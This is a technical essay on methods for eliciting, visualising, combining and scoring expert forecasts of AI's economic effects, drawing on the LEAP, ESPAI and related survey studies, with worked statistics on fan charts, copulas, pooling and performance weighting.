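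Inflation has a 90% chance of being within a 90% band in any one quarter, but if the quarters were unrelated, it would have only a 39% chance of staying within the band for all nine quarters of one of the Bank's early forecasts. An agency that had to act the first time an indicator left its expected range could therefore badly underestimate how often it would have to act.

A fan chart also doesn't show how likely any particular growth between dates is. The share could rise from the bottom edge in 2025, at 2.5%, to the top edge in 2030, at 28%. The probability of that elevenfold growth depends on how closely the levels at different dates are linked, which the expert has to judge separately.

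### What LEAP's bands mean

The main charts in LEAP's report look like fan charts, but their bands show the spread of the experts' median forecasts. At each date, Murphy and colleagues plotted the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of those medians. They warn in the caption that the lines "are not confidence intervals".

The bands therefore show how much the experts disagree, but not how unsure each one is. If every expert gave a median of 18% for 2030, the band would shrink to a point, even if they all thought that anything from 5% to 50% was plausible. Across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement and 49% to the experts' own uncertainty, which the charts omit.

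For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' medians runs from 9% to 30%. A typical expert's own middle range is about as wide, from 9% to 28%. If both spreads are lognormal and independent, combining them gives a middle range of roughly 8% to 41%. A ministry that took the published band for the full uncertainty would prepare for too narrow a range, especially at the top. Murphy and colleagues also publish pooled distributions for two questions, including this one. These are a better guide for planning because they combine the disagreement among experts with each expert's own uncertainty.

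### How people read the charts

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, tested six ways of showing an inflation forecast on 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, such as central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. Each person saw five of the formats, in random order and with made-up data, and earned a bonus for correct answers. The speedometer was a set of dials with the chance of each range printed on them. The dot plot showed the central forecasts of nine forecasters. McMahon and colleagues report these shares of the public answering correctly:

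| Format | Most likely value | Values near the center are likelier | Probability of a given range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 80% | 54% | not shown |
| Fan chart, 70% and 90% bands | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| Plain 99% range | 81% | 60% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 78% | 60% | not shown |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 86% | 65% | 42% |

The fan chart conveyed probabilities best. About 80% of the experts read them correctly from it, but half of the public did not, even with the percentages explained beside the chart. The speedometer did almost as well, but people found it harder to understand. On average, they rated it 3.3 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.1 for the fan chart and 4.9 for the single line.

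A single line contains no information about uncertainty, yet half of the public thought it showed little uncertainty. Many people, including some of the experts, made the same mistake with the dot plot. LEAP's charts also show disagreement, so readers may think the future is well known when experts happen to agree.

In a second experiment, McMahon and colleagues analyzed about 1,600 runs of a forecasting exercise. Participants saw twelve years of inflation data and forecast the next three years. They then received a central bank's forecast, as either a single line or a fan, and could revise their own. Next they learned that the bank had been wrong about the first year, and finally they saw its updated forecast.

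At first the single line was slightly more persuasive than the fan, which left people's forecasts for the last year 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's. But after a large error in which inflation rose away from the bank's later forecast, people who had seen a fan stayed about 0.25 points closer to the best available forecast than people who had seen a line. An organization that repeats its AI survey every year will publish some forecasts that turn out to be badly wrong, so it has good reason to show the bands from the start.

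Sample paths, drawn as a tangle of thin lines, could show how a quantity might change along a single path, which a fan leaves out, but the evidence for them is weaker. In a hypothetical decision about shipping and ice, 138 experts and non-experts saw forecasts of ice thickness as sample paths, fans, box plots or probabilities in words. The format made no consistent difference to their decisions or best guesses. However, the questions didn't test whether people understood how thickness would change along a path, which is where sample paths should help most.

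### Drawing a fan with an expert

An expert can also build a fan while answering, and see what the numbers imply. For work hours, an organizer could do this as follows:

1. Show the measured values on a chart that extends to 2030, with the forecast years empty.
2. Ask for the quantiles at each date, starting with the outermost.
3. Draw the bands, and print the yearly growth along each line.
4. Let the expert drag points or type new values, and redraw the chart each time.
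5. Save the first version as well as the last.

With LEAP's medians, the third step would reveal something that is hard to see in a table of levels:

| | Yearly growth, 2025 to 2027 | Yearly growth, 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% quantile | 53% | 26% |
| Median | 41% | 31% |
| 25% quantile | 41% | 22% |

After 2027 the top of the fan grows more slowly than the middle. An expert might have a reason for this, such as expecting fast adoption to run out of suitable jobs sooner. If not, the expert could raise the top value for 2030 from 28% to about 31%, which would match the median's growth rate. The form should explain that these are growth rates of the fan's lines, and that the share itself could move from one line to another.

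There is very little direct evidence on whether experts forecast better by drawing a fan than by typing quantiles. The Bank's committee worked with draft fans for years, but without a comparison group. The closest experimental evidence comes from McMahon and colleagues, who asked participants for ranges that would "almost certainly include the true value". The form started with a range 1.4 points wide, and many people at first kept it. Experts who are given a ready-made fan to adjust may therefore leave much of it unchanged.

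Most participants also gave ranges that were far too narrow. Between 65% and 75% of them chose a range narrower than the middle half of past inflation rates, which spanned 1.25 points. The payment rules may have contributed, since a narrow range that contained the outcome earned more than a wide one. Seeing the bank's 90% fan widened people's ranges by only about a tenth of that span, and a 70% fan made little difference. The participants were members of the public forecasting inflation, not experts forecasting AI.

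### Axes, history and labels

The experiments support including a wide band and starting with an empty form. The other rules are based on judgment and on the misreadings described above.

- **History:** Show at least as many past years as forecast years, if the data exist. Mark where measurement starts, and don't extend the line backward with a different survey.
- **Axes:** Leave room above the top band. Use an ordinary scale that starts at zero for shares, and a logarithmic one for quantities with no upper limit.
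- **Central line:** State whether it is a median, a mean or a mode. In the inflation example, these differ by up to 0.4 points.
- **Bands:** Give the chance of landing outside as well as inside. The Bank's current note does this by explaining that outcomes should fall outside the fan on 10 occasions out of 100.
- **Source of the spread:** Write "one expert's uncertainty", "disagreement among experts" or "both combined" on the chart itself, because people often copy a chart without its caption.
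- **Assumptions:** List anything the forecast takes for granted. The Bank's early fans assumed that interest rates would not change, and left out any uncertainty about them. A fan for AI computing power might similarly assume that no government restricts the sale of chips.

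## Eliciting how several indicators move together

A fan chart doesn't show how an indicator's values at different dates are linked, and separate forecasts of several indicators leave out the links between them in the same way. Suppose a finance ministry is designing an income-support fund for 2050. The fund can cope with low labor-force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work), with a low labor share of income, or with weak economic growth, but not with all three. An expert gives each of them a 10% chance of reaching a level that the ministry considers bad. The chance that all three do depends on how they are linked:

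| | All three bad | At least one bad |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27% |
| Strongly linked (correlation of 0.8 for each pair) | 4% | 17% |
| Perfectly linked | 10% | 10% |

A ministry that assumed the indicators were independent would plan for a one-in-a-thousand event when the true chance might be one in 25. Strong links between indicators also make it more likely that none of them is bad, which matters to an agency that has to act whenever even one is bad.

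Ignoring links can also make a plan look riskier than it is. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary airline owner who is considering buying a used plane. Higher ticket prices tend to go with fewer hours flown, so the two risks partly cancel out. Expected profit is about $12,400 with or without these links, but the standard deviation of profit is $20,206 with them and $23,628 if the analyst assumes independence.

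### Four ways to ask

Take the share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030 (A) and AI's share of US electricity use in the same year (B). Heavy use of AI would probably raise both. Organizers can ask about the link in several ways, and each answer in the last column implies a correlation of about 0.59:

| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | How strongly are A and B correlated, from −1 to 1? | 0.59 |
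| Same side of the medians | What is the chance that A and B will both be above your medians or both below them? | 70% |
| Conditional quantile | If A turns out at your 90% quantile, at which quantile do you expect B? | 73% |
| Shared cause | How much of the variance in A and in B would disappear if you knew how capable AI had become? | 59% of each |

The same-side probability is 50% for unrelated indicators and 100% for perfectly linked ones. It equals the chance that B is above its median given that A is above its median, so organizers can use whichever wording experts find easier.

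A similar question is about two random draws from a population: if one man weighs less than another, how likely is he to be shorter too? This works for people, but Clemen and Reilly point out that it is awkward when there is only one case, such as a single population of an endangered tree frog. Experts on AI would have to imagine two versions of the United States in 2030.

For the conditional quantile, the formula is

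expected quantile of B = 0.5 + ρ × (quantile of A − 0.5),

where ρ is the rank correlation, which compares the order of values rather than their size. Someone who expects a man at the 70% quantile for height to be at the 60% quantile for weight has given a ρ of 0.5. The expected quantile of B can't be further from the middle than the quantile of A, so an expert who answers 95% when A is at 90% has given an impossible correlation above 1.

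The shared-cause method suits experts who think in terms of mechanisms. If nothing else links indicators A and B, their correlation is the product of each one's correlation with the cause. For example, if the cause explains 59% of the variance in each indicator and both correlations with it are positive, those correlations are about 0.77 and the correlation between A and B is about 0.59. *Statistical Dependence Through Common Risk Factors* (Van Dorp, 2003) applies a version of this to projects. The expert estimates how much the range for a task's duration would shrink, on average, if the state of a risk such as rain were known. That answer differs from a share of variance, because halving a range typically removes three quarters of the variance.

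### Which questions people answer best

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods of eliciting dependence in two experiments. Asking directly for a correlation produced the most accurate answers. Participants also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less.

*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, a review by Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), gives more detail. The participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and its index. They did worst when asked for the probability that two quantities would both be low, and their answers often implied impossible correlations. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy. Participants did well with a seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive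 one, which makes the scale useful for experts who don't work with correlations.

Clemen and Reilly's pilot study found no clearly best way to elicit correlations. They asked 58 business students about three pairs of monthly financial returns, with true correlations of 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. When asked for the correlations directly, the students gave average answers of 0.81, 0.62 and 0.25, which were in the right order but too low for the two strongest pairs. The average error for a single answer was about 0.25, whether students gave a correlation, a conditional quantile or a probability about two random draws.

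An error that large may not matter much. When Clemen and Reilly moved the airline's correlations up or down by 0.25, the standard deviation of profit stayed within 22% of its original value in four fifths of cases. But the income-support fund depends on rare combinations of bad outcomes, which are more sensitive to correlation. If two indicators each have a 10% chance of being bad, the chance that both are bad is 3.2% if their correlation is 0.5 and 5.6% if it is 0.8.

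Other evidence is mixed. In one study that Werner and colleagues describe, 14 experts judged how sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in Alabama were related. The three most accurate experts gave correlations directly, but conditional probabilities were more accurate on average. Werner and colleagues also cite a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press as evidence that even trained statisticians struggle to judge correlations from a scatterplot, but Clemen and Reilly cite the same study as evidence that trained people do it reasonably well.

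Werner and colleagues think the same-side question deserves more attention because it is simple and needs few assumptions, but they cite no test of its accuracy. They also report that the experts who were best at forecasting single quantities were not the best at judging the links between quantities, so organizers can't assume that a good forecaster of GDP also knows how GDP and employment move together.

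Experts have no experience of an economy with very advanced AI to draw on, as students do when they judge how height and weight are related. It therefore seems sensible to ask experts for both a correlation and a same-side probability, and to show them any conflict between the two. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging several methods improves accuracy, although each added method helps less than the last.

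### Joining the forecasts with a copula

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. In symbols,

P(A ≤ a and B ≤ b) = C(F(a), G(b)),

where F and G are the expert's separate cumulative distributions and C is the copula. Organizers can therefore ask for quantiles first and links later, because adding the copula leaves the quantiles unchanged.

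The normal copula takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution, but the indicators themselves can have distributions of any shape. Oakley (2024), in *Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas*, shows how to build one with the SHELF software. For work hours and electricity, the steps are:

1. Ask for the same-side probability p, and convert it with r = sin(π(p − 0.5)), using radians. An answer of 70% gives a correlation of 0.59, and 80% gives 0.81.
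2. Draw two numbers from standard normal distributions with that correlation. Suppose they are 0.67 and 0.
3. Convert each number to its quantile. Here they are 75% and 50%.
4. Look up those quantiles in the expert's forecasts. For an expert whose answers match LEAP's medians, the 75% quantile for work hours is 28% and the median for electricity is 7%. This simulated 2030 therefore has AI assisting 28% of work hours and using 7% of electricity.
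5. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the combination of interest occurs.

### Joint extremes

With a correlation of 0.59, the normal copula gives B a 38% chance of being in its worst 10% when A is in its worst 10%. For the worst 1%, the chance is 18%, and it falls toward zero at more extreme levels. Under this copula, the most extreme outcomes are almost unrelated, but in practice a single shock, such as a financial crisis, may push many indicators to extremes together.

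The t copula, which is based on Student's t distribution, allows for joint extremes. With the same correlation and three degrees of freedom, the chance levels off at about 37% as outcomes become more extreme. An expert's 70% answer about the medians fits both copulas exactly, so it can't show which one to use. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) explains that correlation is a natural measure for normal and closely related distributions, but risk managers need to look beyond it. Werner and colleagues criticize the financial industry's wide use of the normal copula before the 2008 crash.

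The remedy is to ask about the extremes. One method in their review starts from causes. For example, an expert might think that if labor-force participation falls to an extremely low level, there is a 60% chance that the cause will be AI replacing workers and a 40% chance that it will be something else. If the expert also expects labor's share of income to be extremely low in 70% of the AI cases and 10% of the others, then the chance that it is extremely low when participation is too is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%. The method's developers tried it with actuaries, who they say found it easy.

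Very weak correlations between individual variables can matter too, because they can make totals strongly correlated, as Cooke, Kousky and Joe show. Suppose that employment changes in any two occupations have a correlation of 0.02, which most experts would round to zero. If the changes are equally uncertain, the totals for two separate groups of 100 occupations have a correlation of 0.67.

### When the answers can't all be true

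An expert's answers about pairs of indicators can each seem reasonable but be impossible together. For example, an expert might give a correlation of 0.9 between participation and labor's share, 0.9 between participation and household income, and −0.2 between labor's share and household income. As same-side probabilities, these are about 86%, 86% and 44%.

Labor's share and income can be on opposite sides of their medians only when one of them is on the opposite side from participation. That happens at most 14% + 14% of the time, or 29% before rounding. They must therefore be on the same side at least 71% of the time, not 44%. In a normal copula, the possible correlations between B and C, given their correlations with A, are

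r(AB) × r(AC) ± √((1 − r(AB)²)(1 − r(AC)²)).

Here this gives 0.81 ± 0.19, so the third correlation has to be between 0.62 and 1.

The facilitator should first ask what the expert meant by −0.2. Perhaps the expert was thinking of years with the same level of participation, in which a higher labor share might go with slightly lower income. If so, the answer is a partial correlation, and the overall correlation is 0.81 − 0.2 × 0.19, or 0.77, which is possible.

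If the expert meant −0.2 overall, at least one of the other answers has to change. One of the 0.9s could fall to 0.25 or less, or both could fall to 0.63 or less. SHELF's software prints the allowed range for each answer given the other two, but only for three quantities, and Oakley doesn't recommend the method for more than three.

An analyst can also repair the answers automatically by shrinking all the correlations by the same proportion until they are possible together, which here gives 0.65, 0.65 and −0.15. But this also changes answers the expert may have been sure of, so the expert should approve the result.

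### From separate dates to paths

The same method turns quantiles for several dates into paths if the analyst treats each date as a separate indicator. If an expert's answers match LEAP's medians for work hours, an organizer could ask, "If the share is above 8% in 2027, what is the chance it will be above 18% in 2030?" If the expert answers 80%, and gives the same answer to the equivalent question about 2025 and 2027, the correlation between neighboring dates is 0.81.

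If the 2025 level affects 2030 only through the 2027 level, the correlation between 2025 and 2030 is 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.65. This implies a 73% chance that the share will be on the same side of its median in 2025 and 2030. An expert who expects early leads to persist or fade differently can change that figure.

The analyst then draws three correlated normal numbers at a time and looks up the matching level for each date, which gives one path per draw. The share is above its 75% quantile at all three dates in about 12% of paths, compared with 1.6% if the dates were independent. It starts below the 25% quantile in 2025 and ends above the 75% quantile in 2030 in only 0.8% of paths, compared with 6% under independence. After interpolating between the three dates, the analyst can also find when each path first reaches 10%, which gives a distribution of dates from the same answers.

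### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a shared cause, the pace of AI progress, to forecast many indicators. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and on the assumption that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, in scenarios much like LEAP's. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 were:

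| | Recent value | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor-force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labor's share of income | 55.5% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Economists therefore expect rapid progress to bring faster growth and higher household incomes, but also fewer people in the labor force and more concentrated wealth. Each figure is a separate median, so perhaps no economist expects this exact combination. For rapid progress, the industry and policy specialists forecast faster growth than the economists did (5.3%) but a lower median household income ($95,000).

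Karger and colleagues caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the differences between scenarios aren't purely effects of AI. This matters when estimating how many jobs AI will eliminate, but much less when planning for combinations of outcomes, which requires knowing which conditions occur together, whatever the reason.

Conditional forecasts also have to fit the overall forecast. An expert who gives a 40% chance to a scenario in which growth will almost certainly exceed 5% can't give only a 10% chance to growth above 5% overall. After fitting curves to the economists' answers, Karger and colleagues found a conflict of this general kind in 11% to 21% of cases, depending on the question and date, and left those cases out when they analyzed the sources of uncertainty.

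The scenarios explain little of the uncertainty in the forecasts. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, although the question was about which scenario a panel of experts would choose and had the same problems as LEAP's version. For 2050, differences between the scenarios account for 5.3% of the variance in growth forecasts and 3.7% in participation forecasts. If the scenarios were the only link between growth and participation, the correlation between them would be −√(0.053 × 0.037), or about −0.04.

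One reason is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but not in the twenty years after that. They are also broad, so two people who assume rapid progress may imagine quite different AI systems. A more detailed description of AI in 2050 would probably explain more of the variance in both indicators.

The remaining link, between growth and labor force participation, could be negative or positive. If AI raises output while replacing workers, high growth will go with low participation. But some economists wrote that a mass exit from work, or the unrest that followed, could hold growth back, so both would be low. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being very low under rapid progress. With a normal copula, the chance that both are very low is about 0.07% if their correlation is −0.5, 1% if they are independent, and 3.2% if it is 0.5.

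Karger and colleagues asked for quantiles one indicator at a time, so their data can't show which of these is closest to what economists believe. Comparing economists' forecasts wouldn't show this either. If those who forecast higher growth also forecast lower participation, that would describe how economists differ from one another, but each of them could still think that growth and participation will rise or fall together.

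The study also lacks estimates of how growth at one date relates to growth at another. One of its charts shows the path of GDP to 2050, with shading based on the 10% and 90% quantiles for growth in the late 2020s and late 2040s. Growth rates in between are interpolated, so the top edge assumes that growth stays at its 90% quantile for the whole period. Under rapid progress, an 80% range for average growth over that period would be about 13% narrower than the shading implies if early and late growth had a correlation of 0.5, and 28% narrower if they were independent.

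A future survey could measure the missing links between indicators with a few more questions. For example, it could ask economists to assume that AI progress is rapid and that growth is above their median forecast for that scenario, then ask how likely participation is to be above its median too. Ten indicators form 45 pairs, too many to ask about for every scenario, so organizers should choose the pairs that affect the decision.

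## Combining the answers of many experts

A ministry can't plan with 339 separate forecasts, so analysts have to combine a panel's answers into one distribution. They can average either the experts' probabilities or their quantiles, and the two methods can produce very different ranges from the same answers.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

To make a pooled distribution, the analyst picks a value, such as 20%, and averages the chances that the experts give of the outcome falling below it. Doing this for every value gives the whole distribution. In quantile averaging, the analyst picks a probability, such as 25%, and averages the values that the experts gave for that quantile. With n experts,

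pooled distribution: F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

quantile averaging: Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n

where F(x) is the chance of an outcome below x, and Q(p) is the quantile for probability p.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist 10% of US work hours in 2030 and another expects 30%. Each expert's forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| | Pooled distribution | Quantile averaging |
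|---|---|---|
| Shape | Peaks at 10% and 30% | One peak at 20% |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 points | 5 points |
| Middle 50% range | 10% to 30% | 16.6% to 23.4% |
| 90% range | 3.6% to 36.4% | 11.8% to 28.2% |
| Chance of 15% to 25% | 16% | 68% |

Each expert gives only a 16% chance of a share between 15% and 25%, yet quantile averaging makes that range the most likely result. If the second expert expected 60% instead of 30%, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution would rise to 25.5 points, while the standard deviation from quantile averaging would still be 5. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread from quantile averaging never depends on how far apart the experts are.

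Pooling makes sense when experts hold rival views and one of those views may be right, while quantile averaging makes more sense when they are all estimating the same thing with small individual errors. Quantile averaging is also simpler, because the analyst doesn't have to fit a curve to each expert's answers. LEAP's headline figures for work hours (9%, 18% and 28%) are medians of the experts' quantiles instead of means.

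### Why pooling calibrated experts gives ranges that are too wide

Suppose the share of work hours depends on how capable AI becomes, how willing firms are to use it, and luck. Each has an independent effect with a variance of 1. One expert knows the effect of capability and the other knows the effect of firms' willingness. Each expert's forecast has a variance of 2, to cover the two effects they don't know, and both experts are perfectly calibrated.

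The midpoint of the two experts' forecasts is more accurate than either forecast, with an average squared error of 1.5 instead of 2. But the pooled distribution is wider than either expert's, with an average variance of 2.5, because it adds their disagreement to their own uncertainty. Its 50% range is therefore too wide and would contain the outcome about 62% of the time. Quantile averaging keeps the variance at 2, so its 50% range is narrower but still too wide, and would contain the outcome about 56% of the time.

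The same thing happens whenever calibrated experts disagree. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that the average of calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no events is miscalibrated. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to numerical forecasts and proved that the pooled ranges are too wide. They also note that, in theory, it is best to combine what the experts know, not their distributions. In the example, someone who knew both effects could make a forecast with a variance of 1. No averaging formula can achieve this, but discussion between the experts might.

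Pooling can help when individual experts are overprecise. If both experts in the example gave a variance of 1 instead of 2, their standard deviations would be about 30% too small. The pooled distribution would then have an average variance of 1.5, which matches the actual error. Gneiting and Ranjan think this is partly why pooling works well in practice. But pooling can't correct a mistake that all the experts share, such as underestimating AI revenue by half, because a shared mistake doesn't make their answers differ.

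Analysts who have enough past forecasts and outcomes can also adjust the width of the pooled distribution. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes a method that passes each pooled probability through a beta distribution. When both of the beta distribution's parameters are 1, the probabilities stay the same. Setting both to 2 narrows the pooled distribution by raising a probability of 75% to 84% and lowering one of 25% to 16%.

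### What tests have found

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, by Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013), compares the two methods on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the pooled forecast was overconfident or underconfident.

Cooke found a serious weakness in quantile averaging. In 49 studies since 2006, 530 experts had answered 580 questions from their own fields with known answers. Cooke tested whether the outcomes fell between the stated quantiles as often as they should. The table also gives an informativeness score, which is higher for more concentrated distributions, and a combined score that multiplies informativeness by statistical accuracy:

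| Method | Studies failing the test at the 5% level | Average informativeness | Average combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling with equal weights | 2 of 49 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Quantile averaging | 28 of 49 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| Pooling weighted by performance | 3 of 49 | 1.01 | 0.55 |

Quantile averaging was far more likely than equal-weight pooling to fail the test, but its narrower distributions gave it almost the same combined score. Only 26% of the individual experts would have passed the test, so most of them probably needed the extra width that pooling provides.

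The better method can also differ between the middle of a distribution and its tails, as Yu, Taylor and Meng's *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* found with forecasts of Covid deaths. Another option is to take the median of the experts' probabilities at each value. According to *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, this gives better calibration than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

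### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The variance of a pooled distribution has two parts, which the law of total variance separates:

total variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

For the experts who expect 10% and 30%, the total variance is 25 + 100 = 125. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 20% of the total and their disagreement for 80%. Across LEAP's questions the split is almost even, with 49% from uncertainty and 51% from disagreement.

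For work hours, Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' fitted curves. The last two rows of this table follow from their figures:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the pool | 5.7 points | 22 points |
| Share of variance within experts | 65% | 53% |
| Typical standard deviation within experts | 4.6 points | 16 points |
| Standard deviation between experts | 3.4 points | 15 points |

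Disagreement among the experts grows faster than their individual uncertainty, perhaps because they start from the same recent figure but have different views about how fast AI will spread. The pooled middle range for 2030 is 7.3% to 34.6%, while taking the medians of the experts' quantiles gives a narrower range of 9% to 28%. The pooled range has a lower upper end than the rough estimate of 8% to 41% in the discussion of fan charts, which assumed lognormal spreads instead of using each expert's answers.

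The split can also be used to check for overprecision before the outcome is known. The experts' average squared error always equals the squared error of the panel's mean plus the variance between experts, so it can't be smaller than that variance. LEAP also asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs will come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2030, disagreement accounts for 59% of the total variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 41%. Their average squared error will therefore be at least 1.4 times what their own distributions imply, even if the panel's mean is exactly right.

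For work hours in 2030, the experts' distributions are wide enough by this measure only if the panel's mean is within about 5 points of the outcome. These calculations depend on the fitted tails, and some of the disagreement may come from people reading the question differently. But the calculations still suggest that many LEAP experts are overprecise, which is another reason to prefer the pooled range for planning. Murphy and colleagues caution that pooling may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

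### How the method changed ESPAI's dates

ESPAI's published dates come from pooling the gamma curves that analysts fitted to each respondent's three answers. Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data using medians, more flexible curves, and a single estimate for tasks and occupations:

| Question | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | Mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
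| All occupations | Mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice of curve made very little difference to the combined results, although gamma curves badly distorted some individual answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski's flexible curves can, but using them hardly changed the combined curve, probably because most of the gamma fits were acceptable.

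Using the median put the 80% date at 2103, while averaging the probabilities for tasks and occupations would have put it somewhere between 2110 and 2843. To see why, suppose five respondents give chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 40% and 90% for 2045. The mean is 27% and the median is 5%. For 2150 they give 0%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 77% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher, which makes the group look more certain about the timing. With the mean, a minority who keep giving low probabilities even for distant years can delay the 80% date by centuries.

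Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether it is taken over the probabilities or the years, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The mean of the years would be useless, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For an agency preparing for early automation, the mean of the probabilities seems better, because a large minority who think automation is likely soon may have no effect on the median.

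The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme answers more influence than the ordinary mean does. If one expert says 10% and another lowers their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method for ESPAI, because a single answer of 0% can make the combined probability zero, however many people disagree.

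### Giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions

Weighting all experts equally gives uninformed experts as much influence as good ones. Cooke's method, also known as the classical model, instead weights experts by their answers to test questions from their own field, typically about ten. The organizers already know the answers to these questions or will soon learn them.

Experts who give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the outcomes. The analyst compares these shares, p, with the actual shares, s, over N questions:

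2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. For example, if an expert answers ten questions and one outcome falls below the 5% quantile, four between that and the median, five between the median and the 95% quantile, and none above, the score is about 0.68. If another expert has three, three, two and two outcomes in the same intervals, half fall outside the 90% ranges and the score is about 0.014. The analyst multiplies each expert's score by their informativeness to get their weight. If both experts are equally informative, the more accurate one gets almost 50 times as much weight.

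Performance weighting had the best combined score in 40 of Cooke's 49 studies. Its distributions were about as concentrated as those from quantile averaging, but they failed the accuracy test in only three studies. But this comparison favors performance weighting, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fairer test would use some questions to set the weights and others to score the forecasts.

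Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, found that most of the methods they compared beat the simple average and the median, though most performed about equally well.

To weight experts' AI forecasts by their scores on test questions, organizers would need questions whose outcomes don't all depend on the same thing. If AI advances unexpectedly fast for a year, the most bullish experts will do well on ten questions about benchmarks, revenue and investment, but those questions will mostly have tested whether they expected fast progress. A better set would cover several periods and include subjects that change more slowly, such as electricity use and employment. It could also include past figures that experts are unlikely to know, such as the share of work hours assisted by AI in a particular occupation last year.

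Luck is another problem in large panels. Suppose all 339 LEAP experts were equally overprecise, so that each of their 90% ranges had only a 50% chance of containing the outcome. On ten independent questions, about 19 experts would still capture at least eight of the outcomes by chance. Organizers of a large panel therefore need more test questions, or weights that stay closer to equal until experts have longer records.

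Experts who make good short-term forecasts may not be good at forecasting 2040. Organizers could weight experts by the accuracy of their LEAP forecasts for the end of 2025, then check whether the weighted forecasts for the end of 2027 beat the equally weighted ones. Until weighting passes such a test, equal weights are the safer choice for the main result.

### What to publish

Readers can't reconstruct a pooled distribution from the median quantiles alone. If every expert had answered 9%, 18% and 28% for work hours, LEAP's published medians would be the same, but the pooled middle range would be 9% to 28% instead of 7.3% to 34.6%. A report should therefore include:

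- each expert's answers before and after cleaning, with an anonymous code that links the same person's answers across questions and survey rounds
- the exact version of the question that each person saw
- any weights, the fitted curves, and the code that combines them
- the pooled distribution and the median quantiles, with the split between uncertainty and disagreement
- the answers to any test questions, and the outcomes.

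Adamczewski published the ESPAI data and code, so anyone can replace the median with the mean and see how the dates change. In a small panel, an expert's employer and job title could reveal who they are, so organizers should publish only broad categories, such as economist or computer scientist, and tell experts before the survey what they will release.

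## Scoring quantile forecasts, and what epidemic forecast hubs learned

Anyone can score a panel's published answers once the outcomes are known. Organizers should choose the score before the survey opens, because experts who know how they will be judged may adjust their answers. If the score only compared each expert's coverage with its target, an expert who knew nothing could reach 50% coverage by giving ranges from 0% to 100% on half the questions and absurdly narrow ranges on the rest.

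A proper score removes this temptation, because experts can expect their best score when they state what they believe. An improper score is easy to choose by mistake. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe one that the US flu forecasting challenge used until its 2018/2019 edition. It gave forecasters full credit for probability they placed near the outcome as well as exactly on it. The organizers wanted a score that was easy to interpret, but this one wasn't proper.

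### A penalty for each quantile

The quantile loss is a proper score for a single quantile. If an expert gives the value q for the quantile with probability τ, and the outcome is y, then

loss = 2τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q

loss = 2(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

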